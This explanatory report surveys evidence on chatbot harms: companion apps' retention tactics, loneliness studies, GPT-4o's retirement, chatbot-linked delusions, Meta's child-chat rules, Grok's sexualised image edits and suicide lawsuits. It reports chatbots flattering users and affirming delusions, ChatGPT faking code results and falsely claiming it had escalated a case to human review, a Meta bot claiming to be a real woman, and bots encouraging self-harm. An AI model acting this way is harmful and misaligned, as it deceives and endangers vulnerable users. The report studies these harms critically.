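The paper's claim that engagement rose "by up to 14×" must refer to the number of messages, since time rose only about sixfold. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the most successful reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages in all five groups. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. In 75.4% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. One replied to the grabbing message by offering to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

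The experiment shows that a well-timed reply can keep people in a conversation they have decided to end and are not enjoying, but staying an extra minute or so with an unfamiliar chatbot is not dependence. Guilt might add to the effect when someone has used a companion for two years, but a single conversation can't test that. The tactics could also drive users away, because in a further experiment they made people more inclined to stop using the app.

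### Evidence that companions increase loneliness

The best-known trial of chatbots' emotional effects, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, appeared in March 2025. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Each group combined one way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with one kind of conversation (personal, impersonal or of the user's choosing). The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

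The assigned voice and topic made little consistent difference. Most clearly, people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the required minimum, so this result is only a correlation. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have used it more, or something else, such as losing a job, may have caused both. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

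Later studies had similar results and the same difficulty establishing cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less interaction with other people. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites several other studies in which companion use was associated with greater loneliness on average and some users became more dependent. If the harm falls mainly on a subgroup, a study of average users will understate how badly that subgroup is affected, while a study of a forum for people with chatbot partners will overstate how common the harm is.

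### Evidence that companions help

Some of the evidence of benefit comes from experiments, which are better able to show cause. De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's account of a seminar. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) specifies that this person was a stranger. The companion also relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to an AI assistant that only helped with tasks. In the longer part of the study, people talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Participants probably felt less lonely because they felt heard.

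A newer experiment suggests that chatbots may not keep matching strangers over time. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that texting a randomly chosen peer every day reduced loneliness over time more than texting a highly supportive chatbot did. The comparison slightly favoured the peers, because participants had briefly met them in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The two results are still compatible, since a chatbot can make someone feel heard on a given day as well as a stranger can, but the stranger may become a friend over several weeks.

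For someone who has no peer to text, the more relevant comparison is between a companion chatbot and nothing. In a six-week study of college students, those given a wellness companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with those not given it. The companion was designed for wellness, so the result may not apply to an app that urges users not to leave.

The most serious claim of benefit is that companion chatbots can stop suicidal thoughts. Maples and colleagues (2024), whom De Freitas and colleagues cite, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% (about 30 people) said it had halted their suicidal thinking. The survey had no comparison group and did not reach people who had given up on the app, so its results don't show how many would have recovered anyway or how many Replika made worse. Other research by De Freitas found that companion chatbots often respond inadequately,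 and sometimes harmfully, to users who disclose a mental health crisis. Lawsuits against Character.AI allege that its chatbots contributed to deaths. The students' accounts still deserve to be taken seriously, especially by a company considering shutting down such a chatbot.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

Some people used GPT-4o as a companion, although ChatGPT was never primarily a companion app. Lai collected 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts from 6 to 14 August 2025 and found signs of attachment, such as describing the model as a friend, in about 27%. About 13% mentioned dependence on it for work. One user called the model a partner in a creative business and described its sudden removal as a huge blow. In many posts, users also objected to having no say in the removal, and Lai argues that this lack of choice turned private disappointment into a collective protest.

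OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. It later explained that these users needed more time to move projects to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. About two weeks after restoring the model, the company said GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance".

In September, OpenAI announced a compromise in which its system could move some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Some users experienced this as losing their companion mid-conversation, when they most wanted it, and the protests continued.

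On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and the company believed that newer models, with adjustable warmth and enthusiasm, now met the needs people had described. The affected group was larger than the percentage suggests. If 100 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% would be 100,000 people, and the percentage was probably based on a total that included users of the free version, who could not select GPT-4o.

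Wu collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement, even though users had two weeks' notice this time. In 36.7% of the 22,879 posts that included a reason for keeping the model, users cited trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship. In 28.2%, they argued that nothing else was equivalent (a post could count under two reasons). The posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten each, so they reflect the views of committed protesters rather than those of most GPT-4o users.

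After the retirement, programmers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models. But on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that matched the later GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The latest dated version was from November 2024, so even a technically skilled user could not get quite the same companion back.

### Attachment and grief as separate harms

The Replika and GPT-4o episodes each involved two possible harms. Even while a companion is working as intended, attachment to it may harm a user by crowding out other people, such as a spouse, or by making the user less able to cope alone. The user may also grieve when the companion changes or disappears. Either harm can occur without the other, so a user who only benefited from a companion may still be miserable when it goes.

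Outside reports have documented grief much better than attachment. Grief follows a specific event and prompts people to post, whereas attachment has no such event and the users it harms may be the least likely to complain. The OECD's incident monitor recorded the distress over Replika's update as *Emotional Harm After Replika AI Chatbot Removes Intimate Features* (2023). In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) list grief over discontinued companions among the harms that Reddit users increasingly describe.

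Changes meant to reduce users' attachment to a chatbot can cause grief, because users recognise their companion by the same features that made them attached to it. A company can make the chatbot less affectionate, limit its memory or hand emotional conversations to another model. New users see these as features of the product, but existing users may feel that someone else has taken their companion's place. De Freitas and colleagues call this "identity discontinuity", and expected it to follow any change that damaged the relationship, including a colder manner or a new feature. An age limit creates the same problem for a teenager who already has a companion.

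Trying to spare users grief when a model is retired can prolong their attachment. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) recommends gradual rollouts, published retirement dates and a period when both the old and new models are available. These measures would give people time to say goodbye and perhaps find other support, but they would also give dependent users more months with the old model. If the new model is warm enough to console these users, they may become dependent on it instead. OpenAI took this risk when it made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 friendlier in response to GPT-4o's admirers.

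The conflict is smallest before an attachment forms, which is a strong reason to test for emotional reliance before release. After release, a company can at least treat new and existing users differently, as Replika eventually did. It let people who had joined before February 2023 restore their old companions, while newcomers never had erotic role-play to lose. This doesn't help anyone whose attachment is already harming them, and it commits the company to maintaining an old model for as long as existing users stay. After getting Lily Rose back, Butterworth was already worried that the developers would forget her.

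## Journalists' reports on delusions, chatbot rules for children and faked nude images

In the spring of 2025, while some users complained about ChatGPT's flattery, others wrote to technology reporters at The New York Times to announce world-changing discoveries. ChatGPT had told them to write, and the newspaper began to investigate.

Unlike scattered complainants, reporters can look for similar cases, check people's accounts against saved conversations with experts' help, obtain a company's unpublished documents, and ask the company questions that it must answer or visibly decline to answer.

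### Finding similar cases

Chatbot-related delusions are false beliefs that form or deepen in long chatbot conversations. The press often calls them "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Kashmir Hill's *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (The New York Times, June 2025) brought several cases together.

Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May, after a difficult breakup, he asked it about the theory that reality is a computer simulation. ChatGPT told him he was one of the souls placed in a false world to wake others. He talked to it for up to 16 hours a day and, on its advice, stopped taking prescribed medicines, took more ketamine and cut off friends and family. When he challenged it, ChatGPT said it had manipulated him and 12 other people, and told him to alert OpenAI and the press, including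 Hill. This statement was no more reliable than its earlier ones. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, called it more sycophancy, since it flattered Torres as the first person to expose the scheme.

Hill learned of other cases through friends and strangers. A farmer whose wife had come to see an entity in ChatGPT as her true partner told a friend who worked in AI. The friend posted about it on Reddit and received many similar stories. One came from Kent Taylor, whose son Alexander had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia and had used ChatGPT for years without problems. In March 2025 Alexander began discussing AI sentience with it and fell in love with a character called Juliet. In April he came to believe that OpenAI had killed her, and he died in a confrontation with police.

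Hill compared the cases and could rule out the April update as the whole explanation, because some of these experiences began before it and others continued after OpenAI withdrew it. She also cited a test by Vie McCoy, the chief technology officer of the AI research firm Morpheus Systems. McCoy gave 38 models prompts that suggested psychosis, such as a user's claim to be divine, so the results did not depend on who had contacted a reporter. GPT-4o affirmed such claims 68% of the time.

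OpenAI did not give Hill an interview but said in a statement that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce or amplify "existing, negative behavior".

Online Journalism Awards' *The dangerous consequences of chatbot delusions* describes how Julie Jargon of The Wall Street Journal profiled Jacob Irwin, a man with autism who went to hospital with psychosis after ChatGPT persuaded him that he had made a scientific breakthrough. Her colleagues Sam Schechner and Sam Kessler then found cases by collecting publicly accessible ChatGPT logs, a method that can find people who have never complained to anyone.

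### Checking one man's transcript

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, posted on Reddit about his experience with ChatGPT. The New York Times contacted him, and he gave the newspaper his entire conversation history. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reproduces the resulting analysis, published in August 2025. Brooks had talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days in May, writing 90,000 words and receiving more than a million in reply.

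The conversation began when Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi, after his son showed him a video about it. They moved on to physics, and ChatGPT called one of his remarks "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, said this was where ChatGPT's tone changed from straightforward to flattering. Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT reassured him, as it did more than 50 times when he asked for a reality check.

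ChatGPT then claimed that their new mathematics had broken the encryption that protects payments and private messages. This would have been an emergency, and at ChatGPT's urging Brooks warned security agencies in the United States and Canada. When hardly anyone replied, the chatbot said the silence showed how serious his findings were. By then, Brooks could not easily find anything that would count as evidence against the story.

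The newspaper asked the mathematician Terence Tao whether the ideas had any merit. The formulas did not convince him, nor did the computer programs ChatGPT had written to prove them. ChatGPT had started with real code, then faked its results when the code made little progress. Brooks lacked the knowledge to spot this, and if he alone had complained, readers would have wondered whether he had misunderstood a real calculation.

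Outsiders could also use the transcript to check what OpenAI said about its product. Altman had said that OpenAI tried to cut off conversations heading down this sort of rabbit hole or suggest another way of looking at things. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages, saw no sign of that. Fortune China (2025) covered an analysis of another part of the record by Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years. After Brooks realised that he had been misled, ChatGPT told him it had escalated the conversation to OpenAI for human review. It was so insistent that Adler wondered whether the company had added such a feature since he left. OpenAI confirmed to him that ChatGPT could not do this.

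To see whether other chatbots had the same fault as ChatGPT, the reporters had Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash continue the conversation from several points. Both encouraged Brooks's beliefs much as ChatGPT had. The reporters gave each model fewer than 20 earlier messages and asked for only one reply, so the test can't show whether either would have led Brooks to those beliefs from a question about pi. Gemini had helped Brooks give up his beliefs. When he described the whole theory to it in a new conversation, it put the chance of the theory being true close to zero.

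The New York Times was suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article disclosed, so there is reason to read its framing with some care. But the quoted exchanges and the outside experts' assessments make the Brooks case stronger evidence than most anecdotes.

Brooks had also reported the episode to OpenAI's customer support. After several formulaic replies, an agent acknowledged a "critical failure" in the company's safeguards. The week the article was published, OpenAI announced changes to better detect distress and suggest breaks during long sessions. The newspaper had sent OpenAI parts of the transcript before publication, but this doesn't show that its questions prompted the changes.

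The article led other people to recognise their own experience. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes a man in New York State, identified as James, who had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. He still believed in this mission when he started reading about Brooks, but partway through the article he realised that the same thing had happened to him. He joined the Human Line, a support group that Brooks helped found and that now has about 200 members, and became a moderator. Brooks later sued OpenAI.

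### Asking employees what OpenAI knew

Chat transcripts don't show why a developer failed to notice what its chatbot did. In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries investigated this question by interviewing OpenAI employees. By then their newspaper had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.

OpenAI's investigations team had been searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The company had records of the conversations that reporters were collecting from users one at a time, but nobody there had the job of looking for this problem. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the emails from enthralled users in March had alerted the company to the behaviour.

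Andrea Vallone, a safety research lead at OpenAI, had told the newspaper in August that the company optimised ChatGPT for retention rather than engagement. That is, it wanted people to come back regularly but not to chat for hours, though a person in a delusion may well do both.

In October, two months after the release of GPT-5, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. According to four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages, Turley wrote that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This is good evidence of commercial pressure, but it doesn't show that OpenAI weakened a safeguard to meet the goal. Vasan, who had criticised the Brooks conversation, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that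 developed over many exchanges.

### What clinicians and researchers have found

The New York Times next asked therapists and psychiatrists who treat such patients about their experiences. In January 2026, more than 100 described mostly bad experiences, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. A forensic psychiatrist in California said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of about 30 people she had evaluated over violent felony charges. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after sustained conversations with AI.

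Researchers at the same medical center later searched its records systematically. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) started with the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They searched the notes for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes. Chatbot use had apparently made psychosis worse in 28 patients, or 0.013% of the 215,712. The researchers then classified the chatbot's role.

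| Role of the chatbot | Patients |
|---|---|
| Amplifier: worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object: became the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst: brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Co-author: developed a harmful story with the patient, message by message | 0 |
| None of these | 1 |

Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the patients with psychosis who had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. But 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before. The most vulnerable people may therefore be those in the early phase of a psychotic illness, many of whom already have another mental health problem.

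The absence of cases in which a chatbot helped create the delusion is surprising, because ChatGPT and Brooks seem to have built their story together. Bergson and colleagues probably found none because they read clinicians' notes rather than the conversations. A psychiatrist may note that a patient talks to ChatGPT about a divine mission without knowing whether the patient or ChatGPT first suggested it.

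In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and whose messages showed signs of delusion. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o where the researchers could identify the model. An AI model labelled each message for 28 features, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. It agreed with the researchers' own labels 78% of the time on a sample of 560.

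More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% of them the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, and in 21.2% it misrepresented itself as sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations in which either side expressed romantic interest went on to last more than twice as long. Romance may have kept people talking, or the most absorbed users may have been the most likely to bring it up.

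Moore and colleagues also manually checked every message flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. After the 69 suicidal messages, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. Chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases by the paper's main count, although a figure of 17% appears elsewhere in the paper.

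These logs show what happens in severe cases better than any other source, but the study had no comparison group. Nobody knows how often chatbots tell ordinary users that their ideas are historic. Many participants came from a support group or had already appeared in the news, so the study can't serve as an independent check on whether reporters chose unusual cases.

Other researchers write the user's messages themselves, which lets them compare models under the same conditions. Psychiatrists at Columbia University sent chatbots prompts with clear signs of delusional thinking, and about half of the replies were appropriate, according to Columbia Magazine. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* summarises another experiment, in which chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that users only hinted at.

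A comparison of five models suggests that developers can make chatbots respond more safely to delusional users. 404 Media reports that Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro handled a simulated delusional user worst, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest. The safer models became more cautious as the conversation went on, whereas ChatGPT had failed Brooks in long conversations. All of these models now have successors. *DelusionEval (2026)* argues for testing models on long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people, which collections of ordinary chats do not capture.

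### The dispute over cause

On the day of Hill's first report, the technology writer John Gruber objected to its opening, where Hill wrote that ChatGPT distorted Torres's sense of reality. Gruber (2025) argued that Hill had plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions but none that it caused them. Torres took sleeping pills, anti-anxiety medication and ketamine, and had raised the simulation theory himself. Torres and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality.

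Gruber was right that a transcript can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The same difficulty applies to Brooks, who had no history of mental illness but used cannabis, and used more as the stress grew. Vasan saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and considered the cannabis significant because it can cause psychosis. Brooks disagreed because he had smoked for decades without psychological problems, and his therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

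In earlier decades, patients had delusions about radio and television. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary from October 2025, places chatbots in the same history but identifies one difference: chatbots are fluent and responsive. A man who believes that a newsreader is sending him messages has to make up the messages himself, whereas a chatbot can write them for him and add details at any hour if he asks.

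Some reported cases also look different from a typical chronic psychotic disorder. A team led by Hamilton Morrin at King's College London found clear delusional beliefs but no hallucinations or disordered thoughts in the cases it analysed, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. This might point to a distinct condition, or the press might just prefer to report on people who can still tell a coherent story. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) uses the cautious term "AI-associated delusions".

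In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a psychiatric case report from June 2026, clinicians thought the chatbot had influenced their patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and deterioration, but did not consider it the primary cause of the psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that the evidence so far can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis or even make it worse.

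That conclusion is correct by the standards of clinical proof, since nobody has followed a large group of people and recorded their chatbot use before they became ill. But the case that chatbots worsen existing delusions is much stronger than the case that they cause psychosis in healthy people. Experiments show that chatbots endorse delusions, transcripts show them doing so for weeks, and clinicians have long avoided agreeing with patients' delusions because agreement may reinforce them. A developer doesn't need to settle the rest of the dispute before acting, because telling a man with schizophrenia that his imaginary lover can hear him is a bad reply whether or not the chatbot made him ill.

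### Meta's rules for romantic talk with children

On 14 August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed more than 200 pages of internal Meta guidelines setting out what behaviour by the company's chatbots staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. The guidelines allowed a chatbot to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation, but forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

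A search for similar cases could not have established that Meta's guidelines allowed chatbots to flirt with children. A parent who found a flirtatious message on a child's phone would reasonably have assumed that the chatbot had malfunctioned, but the guidelines treated its behavior as acceptable. Meta had considered the harm in advance and written rules that allowed too much, so a test based on those rules would have passed a chatbot that flirted with a twelve-year-old.

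Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. His account is hard to reconcile with the list of people who had approved the passages. The next day, US senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation. By the end of August, Meta had said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

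Horwitz also reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who'd had a stroke years earlier and recent episodes of confusion. He had been exchanging romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that repeatedly assured him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he set out to visit, although his family tried to stop him. He fell while hurrying for a train and died after three days on life support.

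His family shared the messages with Reuters. They show why he made the journey, though his fall was an accident. His case also involved company policy, because Meta's guidelines did not restrict chatbots from telling users that they were real or from proposing to meet. Meta declined to comment on his death.

### Faked sexual images

Fake sexual images were often public, whereas reporters could examine private chatbot conversations only if users saved or shared them. In December 2017, Samantha Cole of Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was using freely available machine-learning software to put famous actresses' faces onto pornographic performers' bodies. Within about two months, another user had released an app that made this easier, and Reddit had banned the forum devoted to these fakes. The first user's name became the general word for them.

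A hobbyist had assembled the system from general-purpose tools, so no company could have caught this by testing its chatbot before release. Eight years later, by contrast, the images came from a company's own chatbot, Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users discovered they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or undress her further. Grok posted the altered picture publicly, where the woman could see it too.

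Women protested on X, and on 2 January 2026 Reuters counted 102 requests in ten minutes for Grok to put people in bikinis. Grok fully complied with at least 21. xAI answered questions from the press with the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so the total is not limited to nude images.

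On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and on 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations. Reuters reporters then tested the changes by giving Grok photographs of themselves and one another and telling it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round of tests and 29 of 43 in the second.

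### Whether the coverage exaggerates rare cases

Critics could fairly say that news about chatbots consists of extreme cases, since reporters have little reason to profile someone who asked a question and got an ordinary answer. That criticism doesn't apply to the Meta story, which was about a written rule rather than how often something happened, and it applies little to the coverage of Grok, where one ten-minute count found at least 21 altered pictures.

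The coverage of delusions doesn't establish how many crises chatbots caused. The New York Times found nearly 50 crises among hundreds of millions of users, some of whom would have had a crisis that year without any chatbot. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT had affected. Coverage may also inflate later counts by prompting readers and clinicians to connect an illness with a chatbot. Some cases may appear in more than one source, since the seven patients whom the Vanderbilt psychologist described may be among the 28 in the hospital's records.

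But the hospital's figure probably understates the harm. It includes only patients whose clinicians knew about their chatbot use, recorded it and diagnosed a psychotic disorder. Brooks spent three weeks trying to protect the world's computers from a formula, and had suicidal thoughts when he learned that the formula didn't work. The hospital would not have counted a patient like him, because his therapist did not consider him psychotic.

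## Lawsuits over suicides and what courts bring to light

Allan Brooks could give reporters his conversations with ChatGPT, but not OpenAI's records of how it had designed and tested the chatbot. He sued the company in November 2025, as did Jacob Irwin, whom The Wall Street Journal had profiled. Unlike a reporter, a judge can order a company to produce internal documents and make its staff answer questions under oath. By December 2026, though, most of what the public had learned from lawsuits over chatbots seemed to come from the devices of the plaintiffs, many of whom were the families of people who had died by suicide.

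### From complaint to trial

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs describe what they believe happened and which laws the defendant broke. Complaints are usually public, and families often quote long passages of chat logs in them. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died in April 2025, found his conversations with ChatGPT when they later searched his devices. Their lawyers at Edelson PC write in the *First Amended Complaint*, an expanded version of the family's case, that ChatGPT's role would otherwise have stayed hidden.

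Plaintiffs don't have to prove anything in a complaint, and they choose which of several thousand messages to quote. The Raines vouch for their own experiences and allege everything else "upon information and belief", which means they think it is true but do not know it first-hand.

The defendant can then ask the judge to dismiss some or all of the claims. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. A claim that survives may still rest on false allegations, but developers can learn from the ruling what they might be held liable for.

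Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. It could show whether an engineer warned that a chatbot was encouraging dependence, how the model scored on a test, and who decided to release it anyway. Lawyers may learn much more from discovery than the public does, because judges often let companies mark documents as confidential, and many of these become public only if someone later uses them as evidence in open court.

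Families have to hand over information too. OpenAI asked the Raines for footage of Adam's memorial services, a list of attendees, and the names of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the requests "despicable". OpenAI has written that it seeks only information relevant to a case. A defendant that blames other causes for a teenager's death will want to question people who knew the teenager, but the prospect of such requests may deter other families from suing.

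At a trial, both sides' experts testify and a jury decides whether the product contributed to the death. A settlement can end the case before discovery or trial. Settling may be the best outcome for a family, which gets compensation without years of argument about a child's private life, but the public may never find out what the company knew.

### What the families have to prove

Most of the suits use product liability law, which courts developed for things like cars, machinery and medicines. The main claims are design defect, failure to warn and negligence.

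| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | The Raines' version |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The product's design made it unsafe | GPT-4o's memory, humanlike manner and flattery made users dependent on it, and it did not end dangerous conversations |
| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger that it knew or could have known about and that ordinary users would not recognise | OpenAI did not tell users that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations |
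| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care | OpenAI cut short its safety testing to launch GPT-4o before a Google event |

For each claim, the plaintiff must also show that the fault was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

Plaintiffs can bring design-defect and failure-to-warn claims under strict liability, which makes a company responsible for a dangerous product even if it was careful. California courts consider a design defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff has shown that the design contributed to the harm, the company must prove that the benefits were greater.

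Under the second test, OpenAI would have to defend particular choices. The Raines point out that ChatGPT refuses requests for the full text of a copyrighted book, and argue that OpenAI could have made it stop conversations about self-harm too. OpenAI could answer that someone in despair may be worse off if the chatbot stops talking to them. A jury would need evidence on what usually happens to people when the chatbot ends these conversations and when it continues them, and OpenAI is better placed than anyone to have it.

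Strict liability normally applies to products, not services. OpenAI has argued in court that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If it wins that argument, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to show the company was careless, so its internal records will matter even more.

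### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. Garcia alleged that he had become dependent on the app's chatbots, particularly one playing a character from *Game of Thrones*, and that the company had designed them to seem like real people and let them have sexual conversations with a child. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had close business ties to the company. Garcia's lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful-death suit of its kind against an AI company in the United States.

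Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. It based this on its users' right to receive what the chatbot writes, not on any right of the chatbot itself, and compared it to the access to video games and other media that courts have protected. If the judge had accepted this argument, families would have struggled to sue over anything a chatbot told a user, however the company had designed the chatbot.

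In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could assert its users' free-speech rights, but wrote that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. The defendants had compared chatbots with other media without explaining why words that a language model strings together count as expression. The company could have raised the argument again with better support, and other courts do not have to follow Conway, so her ruling was narrower than the rejection of the free-speech argument described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

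Conway also treated Character.AI as a product, but only for claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not for claims about the ideas in a conversation. This distinction may be hard to apply to behavior such as a chatbot's repeated declarations of love, which result from training but consist entirely of words.

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and families in several other states on undisclosed terms. The case had produced a public record of Sewell's conversations and an influential early ruling, but no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

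### What the Raines allege

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Adam had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and within a few months he was confiding in it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, told him it knew him better than his brother did, and urged him to hide something he wanted his family to find so they would stop him.

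They also allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards. Edelson PC traces this through three versions of the company's instructions for the model:

- From July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines called for a refusal, such as "I can't answer that", when users requested self-harm content.
- On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, new guidelines told the model to give users who talked about suicide "a space" to "feel heard and understood", and not to change the subject or leave the conversation. It was also not to encourage or enable self-harm.
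- On 12 February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

The family says OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

Anyone can check the wording of OpenAI's published guidelines, but it doesn't prove why OpenAI changed them. The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. It did not clearly require the model to refuse someone who said they felt hopeless, and a flat refusal could be cruel to such a person. OpenAI may have changed the rule to avoid such replies, to increase use of ChatGPT, or both. The rise in Adam's use after February fits the family's account, but a worsening illness could also have caused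 it without any rule change. Internal messages from the people who drafted the changes would be much better evidence of OpenAI's motive.

The second major allegation is that OpenAI ignored warnings from its own moderation system, which scores messages for signs of self-harm and other dangers. The family's lawyers write that the system flagged 377 of Adam's messages, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. It scored 181 messages above 50% and 23 above 90%. But it gave a score of 0% to a photograph he uploaded on his last night, which should have been the clearest warning.

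The lawyers present these figures as what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time. But they wrote the complaint early in the case, and OpenAI also offers its moderation system to outside programmers, so the lawyers may have run Adam's messages through it themselves. If OpenAI's systems raised hundreds of flags while Adam was alive, the company had information about him and did not use it. If the lawyers calculated the scores later, the figures show only that OpenAI had a tool that could have identified him.

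Even if the flags appeared in real time, it would still be unclear what OpenAI should have done. Just over half of the flagged messages scored 50% or lower, and across hundreds of millions of users, such messages must include many false alarms. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Reading all of those conversations would be a huge task for staff. But a steady rise over four months in one account is a much stronger signal than a single message, and software could respond by moving the conversation to a more cautious model or showing a crisis line.

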